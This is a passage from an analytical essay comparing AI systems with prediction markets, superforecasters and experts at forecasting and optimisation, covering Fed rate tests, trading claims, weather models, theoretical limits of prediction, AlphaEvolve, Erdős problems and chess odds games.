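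On the busy markets, a weighted average of the AI forecast and the market price beat either alone. The best weights were about two-thirds for the market and one-third for the AI, so a market price of 60 per cent and an AI forecast of 90 per cent would combine to about 70 per cent. The less accurate forecast can still improve the average because its errors are different or because it draws on information that the price does not yet reflect.

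The improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 is small, and the 1,610 questions provide less evidence for it than their number suggests, because each group of five shares a single outcome. The events had already happened, so the AI's searches might also have turned up the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 per cent of search results in their tests on past events leaked later information. When they assumed the worst about the affected ForecastBench questions, the system's Brier score rose by only 0.0007, which would be too little to explain the gain from combining the forecasts.

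In the test on 64 open markets, the answers could not leak because nobody knew them yet. The AI was ahead by 0.011, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting an edge that small would take more than a thousand questions. All these results are from 2025, so newer systems might do better.

A more recent paper, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), tested six language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. It did not compare them with market prices, so it doesn't settle whether AI forecasts better than markets. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), against about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate, the share of all the questions that resolved "yes". The models were severely handicapped because they could not search for news. In Bridgewater's test on open markets, the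 AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 without search, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

Many of the questions that governments and companies care about have no market price. Astral Codex Ten points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, while anyone can put any question to an AI forecaster. When a question has no market price, the alternatives to AI are an organisation's own analysts or forecasters it hires. However, an AI system that could see market prices when it was tested may do worse on these questions than its scores suggest.

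### The Federal Reserve test

Interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a demanding test of AI forecasting because professional traders bet heavily on them through futures contracts. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Fed's decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper took steps to keep later information from the AI, and that the AI only matched the market. Harford (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI and interest rates in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

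The Fed makes eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions, which is too few to detect a difference in skill unless it is very large.

The AI also based its forecasts partly on the market prices it was competing with. It wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 forecast, and before the September 2025 meeting it started from Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices. A system that does this will usually produce forecasts close to the market's, whatever its own ability.

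Good Judgment argues that an AI that starts from market prices can never resist a market that overreacts to news. The company says that its superforecasters resisted such an overreaction in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures traders decided that the Fed would stop raising rates. The criticism is reasonable, but developers can withhold the prices. Bridgewater withheld them in its test on open markets, and the AI still forecast about as well as the market.

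The superforecasters may be better than both the AI and the market at this task. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which they were on average 30 per cent more accurate than futures prices on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. The newspaper had also found them ahead in 2023, according to Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. Good Judgment has an interest in publicising favourable coverage, but the newspaper did the analysis. A three-year lead is harder to attribute to luck, even with only eight decisions a year.

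One of the superforecasters' successes shows how small the differences in score can be. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters' Brier score was zero, and a forecast of 92 per cent would have scored 0.0064. If the Fed had left rates unchanged, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

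*Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which the prediction market Kalshi beat professional economic forecasters on Fed decisions. If AI matches the market, it should beat the professionals too, but this inference is indirect because the Financial Times compared the AI with the market and superforecasters, not with professional economists.

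### What trading profits show

If an AI can find wrong prices, its owner should be able to profit from them. A co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen claims to have turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, which the Hindustan Times calls the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The newspaper also reports that another start-up, FutureSearch, had made 6 per cent since June on an initial $100,000 by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from Kalshi's prices.

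Turning $35 into $1.94 million means multiplying the stake by about 55,000. In a fair market without fees, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this by luck. But Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users. If enough of them bet aggressively with small sums, a few would make fortunes by chance, and those are the people who would end up in the news. Thousands of modest wins would be much better evidence of skill than a few successful long shots, so a full record of the bets would help show whether the gains came from skill or luck.

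The trader's success is also weak evidence of what AI could do with large sums. He told Alexander that he could not repeat it because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi. Alexander writes that someone who finds a mispriced contract can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. The AI's main advantage may be that it can check hundreds of markets a week, including small ones that skilled traders ignore.

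No independent auditor appears to have checked either firm's trading. Kalshi's ranking suggests that the $1.94 million profit is real, but doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says only that the co-founder "used AI tools". FutureSearch gained $6,000 over about three months, which a few lucky bets could produce.

A trial that did not pick out winners had much worse results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an experiment in which researchers gave six leading language models real money to trade with for 57 days. All six lost between 16 and 30.8 per cent of their stakes on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1 per cent. The result shows that access to a good language model is not enough to make a profit, but it does not disprove the start-ups' claims, because these were general-purpose models and not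 specialised forecasting systems.

Profits and losses are a poor measure of forecasting skill. A trader can estimate every probability correctly and still lose money through bad timing, or get rich from reckless bets that happen to pay off. An AI can also be less accurate than the market overall and still make money from it. In the earlier example, the market price implied a probability of 60 per cent, the AI forecast 90 per cent, and the combined forecast was 70 per cent. If 70 per cent is correct, a contract that costs 60 cents is worth 70 cents, so buying it is profitable on average, even though the AI's forecast was further from the correct probability than the market's.

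Beating the market will probably get harder as more traders use AI. Mantic, another forecasting start-up, told Hürriyet Daily News that some customers already use its system when they make trading decisions. Their trades help set the price, so an AI that tries to beat the market is increasingly competing with other AI systems.

### Weather and inflation

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of AI beating an expert institution's model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has long produced some of the world's most accurate global forecasts. Its traditional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. The centre runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of the 50 runs produce a storm, the forecast chance is about 20 per cent.

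Google DeepMind's GenCast model learned from about 40 years of weather data how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. In *Nature* in December 2024, Price and colleagues reported that GenCast was more accurate than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' set of 50 physics-based runs on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, such as temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. In February 2025 the centre began running its own machine-learned model every day alongside its physics-based one. It said the new model was better on many measures, by up to 20 per cent.

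AI has therefore beaten the centre's traditional model, but it still depends on the centre's work. GenCast learned from the centre's reconstruction of past weather, and machine-learned forecasts still generally start from a physics-based estimate of current conditions. Weather is unusually well suited to machine learning because the records are detailed, the physics stays the same, and the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. A model that predicts wars or elections has far fewer past cases to learn from.

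Economic forecasting has some of the same difficulties, and in one study ChatGPT forecast US inflation much less accurately than the Cleveland Fed's statistical model. Klement on Investing's *AI can’t even forecast inflation* describes the study, by Huiyi Li of the San Francisco Fed and colleagues. For months from May 2024 onwards, which the versions of ChatGPT tested could not have seen in training, ChatGPT's error was more than seven times the Cleveland Fed model's. Even for months up to April 2023, when the true figures were probably in its training data, its error was more than twice as large.

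Klement's conclusion that ChatGPT is useless for economics goes too far. The study covered one economic series and used models whose training data ended in 2023 or 2024, whereas today's best forecasting systems would have those models search for current data. A new comparison would have to stop the AI from looking up the Cleveland Fed's forecast, because otherwise it could match the bank's accuracy by copying that forecast.

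## How much better than the best humans could any forecaster be?

Nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecaster would be. On geopolitical questions that resolve within months, a machine could probably beat the best humans by some margin, because it could find and read information they miss. For many events, that possible margin shrinks the further ahead the forecast is.

### Why the limit depends on information

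The earlier formula for an expected Brier score comes from averaging two outcomes. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the score is (1 − f)² when it happens and f² when it does not:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If an event's true probability is 0.30, a forecast of 0.40 has an average Brier score of 0.22, and a perfect forecast of 0.30 has an average score of 0.21. Better judgement can therefore remove only 0.01 of the error, because the other 0.21 is irreducible.

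It is irreducible, however, only for forecasters who cannot tell one 30 per cent case from another. Suppose 30 per cent of ceasefires collapse within three months, and local newspapers contain a clue that separates them into two groups. Two-thirds have a 5 per cent chance of collapse and one-third have an 80 per cent chance, which still averages out at 30 per cent. Someone who reads the newspapers can expect to score:

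(2/3 × 0.05 × 0.95) + (1/3 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.085

A forecaster without the clue can do no better than to say 30 per cent every time. Having the clue cuts the error by more than half.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) proves a general version of this for the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The most any method can gain over always forecasting the base rate equals the information the available data contain about the outcome. In the ceasefire example, the clue reduces the uncertainty from about 0.88 bits to 0.43. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) adds that a more complex model helps only if simpler ones fail to use the data properly.

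These theorems rule out large gains from thinking harder about data that contain little information about the outcome, but not gains from finding better data. An AI system that reads election results in Amharic, as Preseen's did, has a lower floor on its error than a forecaster who reads only English-language news.

### Are people already near the limit?

People can be well calibrated without being near the limit of how well anyone could forecast. For example, someone who always says 30 per cent is well calibrated if 30 per cent of the events happen. Showing that people are near the limit would take evidence that no obtainable information could help them better distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't, which is very hard to get. A single forecaster who reliably does better than they do is enough to show that they are not near it.

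Bridgewater's blend of market prices and AI forecasts was slightly more accurate than the prices alone. If that result holds up on future events, it is a little evidence that even market prices, which combine the knowledge of many traders, are slightly less accurate than forecasts can be.

The human scores also limit how much any forecaster could improve on them. As noted earlier, Metaculus's professionals have a Brier score near 0.12 on mostly geopolitical questions. Perfect foresight would score 0, an improvement of about 0.12, and the best achievable forecast would improve on them by less.

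Daniel Reeves thinks there is little room left for forecasts to improve. *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. The markets reduced the typical error by only about 3 per cent in sport and 6 per cent for box-office takings. If motivated bettors barely beat a simple formula, the formula may already be close to the best anyone can do.

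Astral Codex Ten replied that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. The small percentages also make the market's advantage look smaller than it is. In American football, a model that used each team's record beat one that used only which team was at home, and the market beat the record-based model by half as much. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply by looking separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. In those games, the typical errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points for two markets and 13.5 for the record-based model.

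The study is good evidence that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling in professional football. It is much weaker evidence about geopolitics, where forecasters have already improved on a constant forecast of 0.5 by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

Astral Codex Ten then guessed how good the best possible AI might be by supposing that it would improve on people as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor. The table shows what each guess implies for questions with a prediction-market probability of 50 per cent. The last column follows from the middle one if the AI is calibrated.

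| The best AI improves on top humans as much as... | Its average forecast for events that then happen | Its Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 54% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on earlier professionals | 56% | 0.22 |
| chess programs improved on top human players | 62% | 0.19 |

A forecaster averages 54 per cent by saying 64 per cent on half of the questions and 36 per cent on the other half, if both probabilities are correct. Someone betting against the market would find these forecasts very valuable, even though the average is only slightly above 50 per cent.

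The guesses are rough. Astral Codex Ten describes some of the underlying figures as napkin maths, and the second row relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record. The chess comparison is the weakest because chess involves no chance, so it cannot show how much of the error in forecasting wars no forecaster could eliminate. Astral Codex Ten gives a 70 per cent probability that AI will go far beyond top humans, but the evidence supports some improvement more strongly than a very large one.

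### The argument from chaos

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence brings diminishing returns as the forecasting horizon grows. At first, more distant events take more skill and data to predict, so a sophisticated forecaster gains an advantage. But many real systems are chaotic, so small differences now grow into large ones later. Beyond some horizon, even a much cleverer forecaster can't beat a simple rule such as the historical average.

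In support, they cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters. He advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort improves the forecast, and to skip both "clocklike" questions, which rules of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can.

A simple calculation shows how severe the limit can be. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. The extra horizon that a forecaster gains from a more exact starting point is:

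extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in exactness)

If errors double every two days, knowing the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A million-fold improvement adds only 40 days. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. If errors about the course of a war doubled every two years, the same 1,000-fold improvement would add 20 years. Nobody appears to have measured doubling times for politics, so the argument shows that each 1,000-fold improvement adds the same amount of time, but not how far ahead political events could be predicted.

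Barak and Edelman also offered the Swedish army test scores as evidence that intelligence matters less in long-range decisions. Besides doctors and the chief executives of large firms, they listed mayors at about 0.6 standard deviations above average, members of parliament at 0.7 and economists at 1.0. They argued that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

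The figures fit that argument less well than they seem to. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4, those with 25 to 249 employees about 0.6, and those with at least 250 about 0.85. This rise is mild evidence that ability matters more in bigger jobs, although large firms may simply recruit from more selective universities. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that IQ stops being a useful measure at the high end, where people have different strengths, such as business sense or charisma. The scores are also evidence about who gets the job, and don't directly measure how far ahead anyone can forecast.

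A different objection, from a reader of the essay, is that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. This is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title. But the AI would still have to recognise the working strategy in advance, and in a long list of candidates, many will look good only by luck.

### Does history settle down?

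Kosoy's main reply was that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Their argument works for systems that have a limited range of states and settle into a fixed distribution, such as a deck of cards being shuffled. After enough shuffles, the original order gives no clue to the next card, and further shuffling doesn't change the chances of each card.

Economies and technologies have not settled down like this. Output and technical knowledge have long kept growing and remain far from any physical limit. Kosoy concluded that an AI could still have a large advantage over people in long-term planning.

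Barak answered that such processes combine a trend, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything can, with a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are more sensitive to noise, and pointed to theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs.

Suppose, for example, that each of several reported facts has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A prediction that depends on one fact is right 90 per cent of the time, but a prediction that depends on whether an even number of ten facts are true is right only about 55 per cent of the time, because each mistake reverses the answer.

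Kosoy doubted that the theorems apply and thought a more rigorous argument was needed to show that they do. She also pointed out that processes run on many timescales, and that the slow ones can respond to where the fast ones settle. A planner could therefore start with the slow processes and work back to what to do now.

Kosoy and Barak are both right: chaos in some parts of the world does not erase all information about the distant future, but this leaves open whether a cleverer forecaster would beat a trend line. Neither established whether the predictable part of the future is simple or complex. In climate science, finding the predictable part took sophisticated work. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2056, but scientists used physics to predict global warming before the temperature records clearly showed it, when a trend line would have missed it.

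The lowest achievable error may even be smaller for some distant questions than for near ones. Astral Codex Ten's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might answer that with confidence, while the winner of next week's football match would remain close to a coin toss.

### Tests of the two-week weather limit

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system, and meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each further improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less, and a 1,000-fold improvement would probably add well under 20 days.

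Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, using Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until GraphCast's output matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

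Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days.

Such models also may not show the true limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) added tiny errors to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions. The errors grew much more slowly than physics implies they should, so the model made the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but nobody has yet beaten it by much with a real forecast of day-to-day weather.

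### Life outcomes and online sharing

The best-known test of the limits of prediction in human affairs is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2020). The 160 teams received up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 US families, from surveys and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, then predicted six outcomes for the rest, including school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job.

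The teams did badly. Salganik and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than if the team had guessed the average. A model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or family when the child was nine, did almost as well as the best entries.

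*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes, because only 6 per cent of families faced eviction while 21 per cent had a layoff. Someone who gave every family a 6 per cent chance of eviction would get an excellent Brier score of about 0.056, and the best entry lowered it only to about 0.054. A forecaster can therefore get a low Brier score while almost completely failing to identify the families at risk.

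The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and tended to be wrong about the same families. This suggests that the data were the main problem.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. A girl they call Bella did much worse at school than expected after her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles, who attended an online school, moved to the basement for a term and played video games. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for him, but he got 1.75. Both changes came after the last survey the teams could use, so no method could have found them in the data.

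Other causes already existed at the time of the surveys, but the surveys missed them. When Lola's mother's life was chaotic, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, which didn't convey how bad their fights were.

Lundberg and colleagues distinguish irreducible error from learning error, which comes from not making the best use of the data. With 2,121 training cases and nearly 13,000 variables, learning error may have been large too. A modern AI system could draw on knowledge from outside the dataset, which might reduce it. The Challenge therefore shows that 2017 methods could predict little from these data six years ahead, but it doesn't set a limit on how well an AI could predict if it could keep collecting information until the week before the outcome.

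The spread of posts online is also hard to predict in advance. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) tested how well models could predict how widely Twitter posts would spread. Even with extensive data on users, content and past success, the best models explained less than half of the variation. In simulations, much better prediction was possible only with near-perfect knowledge of each post's quality. But the models made their predictions before sharing began, and a forecaster who can watch the first hour has a much easier task.

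### Conditional and causal questions

AI systems are weak on conditional questions, and even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing between policies.

Suppose the economy has an even chance of being weak on election day. The opposition wins 80 per cent of the time if the economy is weak and 30 per cent if it is strong. Whoever wins, a recession follows 40 per cent of the time if the economy was weak and 10 per cent if it was strong. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 32 per cent chance of recession if the opposition wins and 17 per cent if it loses, even though the election result does not affect the economy.

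A causal forecast has to remove this distortion. One way is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant factors, then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast, but an AI could do it easily. The method still fails if it leaves out an important factor or if the AI's forecasts for each combination are poor.

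Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. That could show whether AI systems can tell ordinary, conditional and causal questions apart. Success in a game with fixed rules would be only modest evidence that they can forecast the effects of a change in real tax or policing policy.

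### Distant events and AI progress

Researchers could test long-range AI forecasts without waiting years for results by building a model without any information from after some past date and having it predict the decades that followed. They would have to remove every trace of later events from its training data, which is difficult. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, so people may not be a strong standard of comparison.

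Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and OpenAI has since claimed a result on one of them.

Some experts see nothing unusual in this, because events with a 5 per cent chance do happen, and questions about AI progress are so closely related that several misses may amount to a single mistake. Others think the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly works badly when the technology is improving quickly. The second explanation seems more likely, because the errors have been in the same direction for several years. If it is correct, these forecasters are not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense.

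*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI research, giving both the same evidence. People were better at judging what was feasible, how it would work and when it would happen. On timing, they scored 0.65 and the model scored 0.54. GPT-4o is now an old model. The advances had also already happened when people answered, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the results.

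### Differences between subjects

AI accuracy also varies a lot by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 on 25 questions in each of six subjects, without web search. The models answered 84 to 88 per cent of geopolitical questions correctly, but only 48 to 60 per cent in sport and 40 to 56 per cent in finance. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 in geopolitics and 0.28 in sport, where it would have done better by always answering 0.5.

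Some of the Brier scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 88 per cent of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.34. The model may have reported its confidence in its answer, while the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes". This problem does not affect the percentages of right answers, but with 25 questions per subject, each answer moves them by four points. Geopolitical questions may also be easier because many are about dramatic events that usually don't happen.

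Recent news improved forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. GPT-5's score, where lower is better, improved from 0.26 to 0.23 in finance but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 in entertainment. In one case, a model had correctly predicted that applications for a programme called MATS would open in March, but changed its answer after reading news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which shares the abbreviation. More information reduces the lowest achievable error, but a forecaster who misreads it can end up further above that minimum than before.

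### What this means for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and results so far have not contradicted them. The parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 and the near-tie in Metaculus's contests are what we would expect if people were close to the limit, but also if AI were passing through the human level as it improved. Another year or two of results will therefore be more informative than the tie.

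In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reasoned that irreducible error is high and that people are already close to the limit it sets. That reason is weaker than the prediction they based on it. The strongest evidence for hard limits comes from predicting how children's lives will turn out over six years, how widely posts will spread before anyone has shared them, and what the weather will be weeks ahead. Most questions in the forecasting contests resolve within months and reward wide reading, where a machine has the clearest advantage. The prediction seems more likely to hold for one-off events several years away, although hardly anyone will be able to test it on such events soon.

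If an AI beat a team like Metaculus's professionals by 0.02 in Brier score on the same few hundred questions, that would be strong evidence that the best human forecasters are not near the limit of accuracy. To check that the AI had not won only through better calibration, researchers could use earlier questions to estimate how over- or underconfident the people are, correct their new forecasts accordingly and score both sides again. If the AI still led, it would have been better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the people would not have been near the limit.

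## Do AI systems find better solutions and plans than people and organisations?

AI systems now often find better solutions than skilled people when a computer can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. For plans whose results take months to appear, such as those for running a firm, there is much less evidence, and it shows no clear AI lead.

### What optimisation needs

A machine can improve a solution by trial and error if a program can score each attempt without a person's judgement. Each trial must also use few resources, because the search may need thousands of trials. Finally, a failed trial must do no lasting harm, so that the search can return to an earlier version and start again.

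Speeding up a piece of software meets all these conditions. A program can time each new version in seconds and delete the slow ones. Setting the price of bread meets them only partly. A shop can measure its sales, but each trial takes weeks and may drive customers away. A government deciding whether to go to war gets one trial, cannot undo it, and may never agree with its critics on how to judge the result.

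A planner who cannot run real trials has to predict what each option would lead to. These conditional forecasts often cover long periods, and they are the kind AI systems are weakest at or have barely been tested on. The planner can instead run trials easily in a simulation, but a plan that works there may fail in reality wherever the simulation is wrong.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is one of the best-documented systems of this kind. It combines language models with an ordinary program that does the scoring, and works in a loop:

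1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. The highest scorers become the starting points for the next round.

Older evolutionary methods changed their candidates largely at random, and random changes to code usually break it. A language model makes changes that a programmer might try, so the search wastes fewer trials.

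The programs in the loop are often search methods themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. A call to the language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but a single call can start a search through millions of possibilities that takes little compute.

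The first gains came from Google's own computers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a calculation used to train the Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The overall saving was much smaller because the calculation took up only about 5 per cent of training time, judging by these two figures.

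Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds results from other firms. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent over a solution that was already heavily optimised, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. The firm had its own route-planning methods, so it was harder to beat than a person planning routes by hand. But the two figures imply that the routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year, so the test probably covered a small part of the business. Google DeepMind also chose which successes to publish and did not say how many attempts failed.

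### Where AlphaEvolve fails

Georgiev and his co-authors, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but on some problems it did worse than people already had.

It sometimes struggled when the score didn't reflect progress. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. Counting the touching pairs gives the same score whether two cylinders are a millimetre or a metre apart, so it doesn't guide the search towards closing the gap. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster.

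Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, it failed to find sets of points as small as the best known ones, but it succeeded when the mathematicians ran it again and told it only that sets of that size were possible. So in many of its results, an expert using AI did better than experts working without it.

The mathematicians took a few hours on average to set up a problem, but working out what to ask for can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A firm that doesn't know exactly what it wants would have the same difficulty, however good its optimiser.

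Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The method is also easy to copy. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

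A mathematical proof is hard to find but can be easy to check. If someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can verify every step. This lets researchers test AI on problems whose answers nobody knows.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as the most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help or internet access.

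OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but that solution cost $405 and did not count.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved problems. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated from the main test that a solution costs roughly $10,000, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem.

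One of the five dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

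Astra's score of two out of 68 is low, but Bloom included only problems that nobody had solved. On the problems it solved, Astra succeeded where the whole mathematical profession had not, in some cases over decades. This does not show that Astra is better at mathematics than the profession, because the test left out everything that people had already proved.

The test may also understate what the models can do, because they had to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

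By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The increase from five to 17 in two months suggests that AI could do far more than it did in the $300 test. But 17 out of 68 is not a success rate, because AI companies have disclosed little about how many problems they try and what they spend.

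Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, and that in much of mathematics the harder part is finding the right question.

### Making training code run faster

Anthropic gives each of its new models some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

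These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time is a better guide to the gains possible when engineers have already worked hard on the code. Claude and the researcher started from the same code, so the comparison between them is still fair in that respect.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the human result represents at most a day's work by one person, while firms that spend heavily on training have whole teams working on such code for months. Anthropic's test is good evidence that AI beats a skilled individual at a short, well-defined optimisation task, but much weaker evidence that it beats an expert team with plenty of time.

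### Chess with missing pieces

An AI system competing with governments or large firms would probably start with fewer resources. In chess, we can measure how far skill makes up for such a disadvantage by having the stronger player start without some of their pieces, which is called giving odds.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program. In recent years, several people working independently of the main Leela project have built versions that specialise in giving odds. The table combines results from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026). A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Ratings use the international chess federation's scale, on which grandmasters are typically above 2500.

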